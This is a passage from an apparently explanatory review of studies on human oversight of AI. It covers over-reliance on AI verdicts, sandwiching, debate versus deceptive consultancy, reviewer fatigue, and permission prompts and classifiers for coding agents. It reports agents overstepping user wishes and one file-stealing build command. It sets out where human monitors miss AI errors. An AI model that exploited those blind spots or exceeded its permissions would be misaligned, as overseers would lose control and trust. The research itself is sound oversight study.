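When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their overall accuracy was 69.8%. They were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, so by the formula they must have been right on only about 45% of those it had judged wrongly.

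| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The drop from 61.5% to about 45% is over-reliance, because raters did worse than they would have done alone. It happened even though the screen warned them that the AI's work could be misleading and the instructions told them to be critical. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance.

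The quoted evidence avoided this problem, perhaps because it was often sound even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Raters still under-relied on the AI somewhat, since they were wrong on about a fifth of the sentences it had judged correctly. Neither search results alone nor the two-sided arguments made a significant difference, so raters may have ignored them.

The harm from showing reasoning and a verdict is better established than the benefit of showing evidence. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. Even if none of them had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would look as different from no help as showing evidence did. Showing evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other kinds of help.

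### How a better assistant can hide its errors

The difficult sentences made the assistant unusually unreliable, which favours a display that keeps people thinking for themselves. Suppose instead that the assistant became more accurate while raters responded to correct and incorrect help exactly as before. The formula gives these results:

| Assistant's accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy with evidence | Reviewer's accuracy with reasoning and verdict | Assistant errors uncaught per 1,000 items: evidence | Assistant errors uncaught per 1,000 items: reasoning and verdict |
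|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.5% | 73% | 70% | 142 | 217 |
| 80% | 76% | 78% | 72 | 110 |
| 95% | 79% | 84% | 18 | 28 |

Above about 74%, the display with the verdict gives the higher average. A developer who looked only at averages would choose that display, even though reviewers using it would accept over half of the assistant's mistakes.

Reviewers would probably respond differently to a better assistant. They might check it less carefully, and its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. Suppose that their accuracy when the assistant is wrong fell from 45% to 20%. With a 95% accurate assistant, their overall accuracy would still rise from 70% to about 83%, even though they would catch a smaller share of its errors.

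A reviewer who copied every verdict of that assistant would be right 95% of the time, which is higher than the accuracy for either display in the table. But that reviewer would be useless for oversight because they would never catch the assistant's mistakes. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy separately for cases where the assistant is wrong, for example by planting errors in its output.

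### Practice, bonuses and time

Google DeepMind later repeated the fact-checking task with the same pool of raters. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. *Human-AI Complementarity* attributes the increase to the raters' experience with this and similar tasks, though some of it may reflect which raters came back.

The practised raters no longer benefited from the evidence. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time when working alone, but only 70.0% when they saw everything the AI had produced, including its reasoning, verdict and confidence. The best display for a beginner may therefore not help the same person later, and one that steers them more towards the AI's answer may make them less accurate.

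Practice may also explain some of the two-point gain from 89.3% for unaided people to the 91.3% in the earlier table, because the researchers had opened the experiment with evidence to everyone who had taken part before. When practised raters worked both ways in the later experiments, the evidence made almost no difference. Sending doubtful cases to people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without the evidence and 90.5% with it, both higher than the AI's 87.7%.

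The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it. Unaided raters with the bonus did somewhat better on the sentences that the AI had judged wrongly (67.1% right, compared with 61.4% without it), but not significantly better overall.

Raters also took longer per sentence with every type of display than with no help, and longest when they saw only search results. Displays like these are therefore unlikely to help an organisation that mainly wants to review more items.

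### How typical these results are

Other experiments have found that people often fail to improve on an AI that is better than they are. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

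It mattered greatly who was better to begin with. If people were better alone, the combination beat the better party by 0.46 standard deviations. If the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment in the collection used the same setup and an equally accurate AI for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
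| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. This would explain why Google DeepMind's method worked. On the full set of sentences, people could not beat the AI even with help. Routing gave them only the cases where they were better than the AI, so their judgement could improve the results.

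The results varied widely between experiments. In the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), about 85% of them came from decision tasks, which involve choosing between fixed options. Combinations did better when creating content, such as text or images, although their advantage over the better of the human or AI alone was not statistically significant. Writing a critique may resemble creating content more than choosing a verdict does, which could be one reason why CriticGPT helped contractors write reviews but not choose between two solutions.

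Adding the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this may be because most participants had no chance to learn how far to trust the AI. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that studies typically had one session and no practice, with a median of 30 cases. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

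In studies that gave explanations without this feedback, people with AI did worse than the better party by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included no gain. None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test this directly.

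It is hard to give overseers feedback because they often judge cases whose right answer nobody knows. Planted errors are an exception, since a supervisor could tell reviewers soon afterwards which ones they had missed. The same errors could therefore be used both to test reviewers and to train them.

Even experts miss many errors in AI output. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge for teaching videos and a test in which experts checked its output for planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 51% of false positives, where the AI reported something that was not there, but 40% of false negatives, where it missed something that was there. The CriticGPT contractors similarly deleted comments more often than they added them. Reviewers may find it easier to reject a doubtful claim than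 to notice a missing one, so a critic's omissions are a particular concern.

The experts also rated the videos themselves, both without and with the AI's output. They revised 21% of their ratings when the output contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Their verdict on the AI was therefore partly separate from their own rating of the video, and they could recognise an error without changing that rating. A system that records only the final rating would miss some of what the experts noticed.

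### Choosing the form of help

A designer should first measure how accurate the people and the AI are separately, on the same realistic cases. If people do better on some identifiable group of cases, the AI can send those cases to people and keep the rest. Low AI confidence is one way to identify such cases, but only if the AI's accuracy falls as its confidence does. The designer should set the confidence threshold on one batch of cases and test it on another, as in the hospital audits, and should still give people a random sample of the cases the AI keeps.

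For new reviewers judging facts, search results with quoted evidence are the best-supported choice. Reviewers should not see the AI's verdict, at least until they have recorded their own. Once they have more experience, the designer should again compare their performance with and without the evidence and remove it if it no longer helps, which would also save time.

A critic suits long outputs in which people miss most of the faults on their own, as with the inserted bugs. Each comment should point to a specific place and describe a fault that the reviewer can confirm, ideally by running the code. The designer can set how many comments the critic makes by weighing the harm from a missed fault against the effort of checking. Reviewers should search part of the output before they see any comments, because they can easily overlook faults missing from the critic's list when they are editing it.

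If the AI is better than people on every group of cases that anyone can identify, reviewers who see its verdict will probably be less accurate than the AI alone. The designer could instead let the AI's verdict stand on routine cases and have people audit it, with planted errors to check that the audit works. This is reasonable for mistakes like those in the fact-checking study, where trained raters could still establish the right answer. Where nobody can establish it, the designer can't measure how often either the AI or the reviewer is wrong.

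## Judging claims beyond the overseer's own knowledge

Researchers cannot directly test overseers on claims that nobody can check. Instead, they recruit overseers who know less than today's experts, have them work without expert help, and then have experts check the result.

### Sandwiching

This design is known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed it from a 2021 proposal by Cotra. The non-experts understand the task but lack some knowledge or skill that it requires. The experts have that knowledge or skill, and the model has most of it but does not reliably use it to give good answers.

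In Cotra's example, a language model has absorbed more medical research than any doctor could read, along with much outdated or false material. People with no medical training try to make the model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Once they are convinced they have succeeded, doctors review the model's advice. If it is bad, the researchers change the method and start again.

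The goal is a method that works the first time, before any expert has checked the result, because nobody could do that final check if the model were more capable than every expert.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues began with a simplified version. Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and published answers to multiple-choice questions replaced the experts. One set of questions, MMLU, came largely from practice exams, from high school to professional level. The other, QuALITY, was about short stories of around 5,000 words. The model had the whole story, but participants had only five minutes, too little time to read it.

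| Who answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method tried | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (estimated) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did much better than either the model alone or people without it. They said it helped to ask for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. Some asked the model about each option in a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, so that it could not just repeat itself. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

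The experiment was small, with four people per task answering 100 questions in each condition. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group because these two people did so well alone (84% and 89%) that they hardly counted as non-experts. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers could not, although their accuracy barely improved over time. They were overconfident on the exam questions, where the four people's combined vote was right only 81% of the time when it reached the maximum confidence of 99%.

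### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggested a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. They will score 40% + 60% × 25% = 55%. Suppose also that the model answers 60% of the questions correctly, both among those the person knows and among those they don't. If the person copies the model instead of guessing, their score rises to 40% + 60% × 60% = 76%. These figures are close to the real ones, yet the person never judged whether anything the model wrote was true. Their advantage over the model alone would disappear once the model could correctly answer every question they could.

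Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the original transcripts. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and those who sent more than one message were less likely to be right. A replication showed the same pattern. This fits a strategy of answering at once or asking once and accepting the reply, but it is weak evidence because people also tend to talk longer about harder questions. The pattern did not appear on the story questions, where participants could check the model's quotations, so the reanalysis casts more doubt on the exam result than on the story result.

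Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions on topics that participants would know very little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with a model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. They told participants that the model was usually right, and taught them the questioning strategies that Bowman's participants had recommended.

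Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still below the model's 75%. They would have done better by copying every answer.

The team's count of successful corrections helps explain the shortfall. Participants correctly answered 72 (about 38%) of the 192 questions the model got wrong. To score 71% overall, they must have correctly answered about 82% of the questions the model got right. They therefore rejected a much smaller share of the model's correct answers than of its wrong ones, but its correct answers were three times as common, so participants lost more correct answers by rejecting them than they gained by fixing wrong ones.

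Some of the 72 corrections were also luck. In 20 cases the model argued for the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one earlier. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose mistakes or lies were consistent.

Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting. This gave no significant advantage overall, but those who read the arguments were more accurate than the other half on questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The probabilities given by those who read the arguments were less accurate on average, perhaps because the other half mostly trusted the model, which was usually right.

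### When research makes people more confident

Participants in the first experiment had no outside sources. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar topics, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers gave a probability for each answer at the start, after reading an AI's answer and explanation, and again after their research. The AI was right on 75% of the questions.

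In one question, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The AI explained that one option used the word for crying and the other the word for screaming, and participants could look up both words. Half of the participants also received an AI-written list of points to research, but it did not help. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

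Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer both when it was right and when it was wrong. The effect persisted in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. If an explanation contains five true statements and one false one that decides the question, someone who confirms the five may trust the conclusion more without testing the sixth.

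The experiment does not prove that seeing the AI's answer caused the misplaced confidence, because the easiest evidence to find online about a hard question may mislead anyone. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer and were right 73% of the time. That group is too small, especially with individual scores ranging from 50% to 90%, to show whether the AI's answers helped or harmed accuracy.

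Recchia and colleagues point out that overseers can often guess a model's answer, so hiding it at first may not remove the bias. Someone checking whether a model is safe knows that its answer will probably be that it is safe, and may be inclined to agree because the model is so competent at everything else.

### Why deferring is the result to beat

A person who accepts every answer is right as often as the model. Any method of oversight needs to be at least this accurate, because a less accurate one is worse on average than having no overseer. This minimum was 75% in the first of Recchia's experiments, and it rises as models improve.

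Researchers often test a closely related arrangement called open consultancy, in which the model chooses an answer and argues for it, and a person decides whether to accept it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method beat open consultancy when the judges were human and the model was up to date. Google DeepMind's fact-checking system did score slightly higher than its AI alone, by sending people only the cases where the AI was unsure.

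Deferring to a model is acceptable only if its mistakes are honest and not too harmful. A model that answers every exam question correctly could still lie about what its overseers most need to know. Experiments on debate therefore make a much more pessimistic assumption about the adviser.

### How debate and consultancy work

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Each adviser has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method should favour the truth if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

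*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with questions about science fiction stories. The judge sees a question and two possible answers, but not the story, and first estimates how likely each answer is. Two debaters who have the story then write opening statements at the same time. Each may use 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlights so that the judge knows it is genuine. The judge can then ask questions and change the probabilities, and the debaters reply in turn. After each round, the judge either continues the debate or gives a final verdict.

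Consultancy follows the same steps with a single adviser, the consultant, who gets twice the space. The researchers assign the consultant the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge does not know which. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would therefore be right half of the time.

Judges earned a score for each session, which the researchers used to rank them:

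score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who stops immediately and reports 50% scores −1. Giving 90% to the right answer scores about −0.15 before the penalty for extra rounds, but giving 90% to the wrong answer scores about −3.3. This scoring rule rewards judges for reporting their real uncertainty.

### Human debaters and AI debaters

The debaters and judges came from the same group of 19 people, most of them students on New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Human consultants who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges' average score across all human consultancies was −1.24, which is worse than they would have scored by giving each answer a 50% chance and stopping there. Their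 average in debates was −0.89.

The ten-point difference was only just statistically significant. The researchers also introduced consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, so differences in who took part may have affected the result.

When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 lied poorly, and judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), perhaps because a clumsy lie was a strong clue that the answer was wrong. It also debated poorly, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

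*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result on the same kind of story with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers chose the most persuasive using an automated rating. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the finished transcript.

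Debate also made judges' confidence more useful. Judges who read a finished debate were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. An organisation could accept such verdicts and send the others for further checking.

In tests with AI judges, making debaters more persuasive led to more accurate verdicts, while making consultants more persuasive led to less accurate ones. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated. This could explain why Michael and colleagues found an advantage for debate when the debaters were skilled students but not when they were GPT-4.

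### Who holds the hidden information

Debate has not helped in every experiment. In two 2022 papers cited by Khan and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues reported that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Results probably differ partly because the experiments varied in how much the debaters knew that the judge could not find out.

| Experiment | Advisers | What the advisers had that the judge lacked | Debate | Consultancy |
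|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The story | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | The story | 88% | 78% |

When judges cannot see the story, even a one-sided adviser gives them useful evidence. In Khan and colleagues' study, people who saw no arguments chose the right answer 60% of the time. Consultancy raised this to 78% and debate to 88%. Roughly 18 points of the 28-point gain therefore came from hearing one informed adviser, and 10 from adding a second to oppose the first. The split is approximate because the 60% came from a separate, smaller set of questions.

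Bowman and colleagues say their five-minute limit on reading the stories roughly parallels the design Parrish's team used. If so, judges in the earlier studies had some access to the text, and debaters could tell them less that the judges could not have found themselves. In Recchia's first experiment, judges had no source text and no certified quotations. They read two arguments about law or Lojban grammar and had nothing on the screen that would let them establish which one was wrong.

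Hidden information cannot be the whole explanation, because Michael's students and GPT-4 had the same stories but got different results. The advisers' skill probably matters too. The studies also differed in their judges, questions and number of rounds. A direct test of the effect of hidden information would keep all of these the same and change only how much of the text the judge could see.

### Judges who already have an opinion

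Judges came to the fictional stories without an opinion, which was an advantage. In 91% of Michael's sessions, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly. Their 68 judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite.

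Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate over consultancy was largest for judges with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptical judges also did better with debate, at 69.0% compared with 64.3%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

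The consultancy results show how strongly a single adviser could move people in either direction:

| Judge's first verdict | Consultant argued for | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 90% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 19% |

About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it. Among those with mainstream views, 60% did. Their general beliefs about the disease evidently did little to protect them from a well-argued false claim about a detail. Abandoning correct beliefs too easily was therefore a danger, as well as confirmation bias.

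These figures can also be used to estimate how debate would compare with a more honest consultant. Overall, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. Weighting these figures by how often the consultant is right, as with the fact-checking raters, gives about the 60% that Rahman and colleagues observed. If the consultant were right 75% of the time and judges responded in the same way, their accuracy would be 72%, slightly above debate's 70%, while copying the consultant would give 75%. The two formats would be equally accurate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. A similar estimate for Michael's human consultants puts that point at about 86%.

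Debate's advantage in these experiments therefore depends on how often the single adviser is wrong. If a model usually gives its honest best answer, deferring to it could easily produce higher average accuracy. But when the adviser is wrong, judges are right 70% of the time with debate, compared with 37% with the single adviser. An overseer who worries mainly about rare but serious deception may reasonably accept lower average accuracy for that protection.

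Judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate than after a consultancy, but debate did not eliminate overconfidence. Judges who said they were more than 80% sure were right less often than that.

### What a judge must be able to do

Judging a debate is less demanding than answering the question oneself, but judges still have to follow the dispute. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A few judges changed their minds and ended the debate immediately, so neither debater could challenge their new reasoning. Requiring another round in the last two situations would prevent some of these mistakes. It would not help with an argument too tangled for any judge to find the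 flaw, and judges differ in how well they follow even a clear one.

Judges must also be able to tell whether a quotation supports a claim, since software can confirm only that the line appears in the story. A debater might quote a character who says he has never been to Mars but leave out the next line, in which he admits to lying. An opposing debater can quote the missing line, but a judge facing a lone consultant would have to ask for it without knowing that it exists. Failing to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant was the most common problem in consultancy, occurring in 52% of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues examined and 74% of those in Khan's study.

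An opposing debater helps the judge only by quoting the right lines from the story. In two-thirds of the debates that Khan's judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. The judges could not look for better ones because they had no access to the story.

The third requirement is to resist being persuaded by fluent writing. Most of the judges who gave Khan's team feedback said they relied mainly on quotations. In a separate test with AI judges, verdicts were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the one with the right answer. Human judges might respond differently, but they can apply the same lesson by reading each side's quotations before its argument.

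These skills are harder to use when the evidence isn't all in one document, as it is with a short story. In a debate about contract law, the judge could confirm that a quoted passage appears in a court ruling without knowing that a later court had overturned the ruling. The judge would then depend on the opposing debater to know this and mention it.

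## Time, workload and other working conditions

The judges in the debate experiments worked in short sessions and knew that one side was always wrong. A working overseer may spend hours reading outputs that are nearly all fine. People notice fewer errors when they work for long periods and when errors are rare, and psychologists have studied both effects for decades.

### Long watches and rare targets

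In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. The jumps were easy to see, but the volunteers missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

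People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did. Those who seldom found anything gave up sooner on each picture. Later experiments by the same group suggested that rarity mainly raises people's threshold for reporting a target and has little effect on their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell targets from non-targets.

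Overseeing a mostly well-behaved model creates both conditions, because long stretches pass without incident and failures become rarer as the model improves. If overseers missed failures at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers missed tools, then in every 1,000 outputs they would miss 16 of the 100 failures from a model that fails 10% of the time, and 3 of the 10 from a model that fails 1% of the time. The better model is still safer, but its overseer catches 70% of the failures instead of 84%. Reading a transcript takes more thought than scanning a picture, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the tendency to miss a larger share of failures when they are rarer is still a reason to distrust hit rates from tests in which half of the items are bad.

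### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Coding agents create a lot of this work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user to approve a command before running it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people read these requests.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place.

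| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of those that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

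Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, or 943 commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. At their overall rate they would have caught about 16, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people too.

Testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so tiredness can't be the main explanation. They may have expected every prompt to be harmless, failed to understand the commands, or not cared because the code wasn't theirs.

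That last possibility is one of several limits on the result. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people might be more careful with commands that could damage their own files. Nobody controlled who had long sessions. Testers who click through prompts quickly get through more of them, so the fall to 5% may partly reflect careless people instead of tired ones. Anthropic gives no false alarm rates for this experiment. An earlier Anthropic account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what a user wanted, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

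Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

### Which decisions to put to people

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Together with the experiment, though, it suggests that many users have stopped reading the prompts. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

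A user may reject a plan because they want something different, even if the plan isn't dangerous, but users know what they want better than any classifier does. Permission prompts require users to judge whether a technical command is safe, dozens or hundreds of times a day. A plan covers much more of the task at once and lets the user check whether the agent has understood it.

The classifier's mistakes are also a reason to ask users what they intend. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history, but could say in one answer whether that is allowed.

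A sensible division of work would therefore have people approve plans and say how far their permission extends, while a classifier screens individual commands. Screening would still matter because an agent can depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so the user gets involved when something is more likely to be wrong.

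Some prompts leave out information that even an alert user would need to spot a harmful action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They describe an ordinary-looking command to build a program that includes a malicious component. The component reads the user's private login key, but the prompt shows only the build command. To catch this, the overseer would need to see what the command does to the files.

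### A model of limited capacity

If people pay less attention with every request, sending them more requests could make a system less safe. Turan (2026) explored this possibility in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using a simulation that involved no human reviewers.

The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which the author had labelled as needing approval or a block. A program scored each action's risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a capacity of C reviews, then became less reliable with each further one:

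reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, number of reviews − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
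| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to a reviewer is worse because checking harmless actions leaves less attention for dangerous ones. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue and that nobody fitted the formula to real reviewers. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect also looks optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start.

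The simulated reviewer works alone and takes no breaks. By the same formula, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could split all 125 actions and miss none. The model therefore supports limiting each person's load more strongly than it supports showing people fewer actions overall.

### Busy overseers who still miss faults

An overseer can also put in visible effort without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in a third it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in a third it had a silent fault, which the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

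Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They rarely just accepted the code, since in 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the compulsory check.

In one task, the agent's code for totalling a customer's bill ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. Across all the silent faults, participants produced evidence that could expose the fault in 35 cases, recognised the fault in 30 of them and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more faults in other ways. A manager who counted tests or messages would therefore learn little about how well someone was overseeing the agent.

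Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. They must have spent some of the extra time on repairs, so this doesn't prove that longer deadlines would help people find more faults. But a six-minute limit would probably have cut off many of the successful reviews. The successful participants spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for the others, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that counts time without typing as idle could penalise the better overseers.

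A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the silent fault. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. An overseer of a reliable agent would normally see far more than one correct result between failures.

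### Deciding not to check

Some overseers stop checking on purpose. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake or when the system had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another watched videos while a coding agent worked. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, including one who became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

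Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely they checked an agent's work depended partly on trust, time pressure, the task's importance and the possible consequences. Checking less can be a reasonable way to save time if an action is easy to reverse. The danger is that a run of good results on small tasks may lead someone to trust the agent with a large one. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of a lasting preference.

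Letting people set rules in advance may not solve this. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own rules blocked fewer of the actions that went too far than individual approval or automated review did. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

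A better record of what the agent did can also save overseers' time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. The agent produces a trace, a step-by-step record with text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and found the traces long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve finished attempts were wrong, most often because the agent couldn't find the price of a youth pass and guessed it. Only three of the six people affected noticed.

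The next study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart made this more likely, because a sequence of steps can look sensible even when one of them contains a mistake.

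The researchers then linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and tested this display against the original. The counts of correct verdicts below are calculated from the study's reported percentages and average ratings.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
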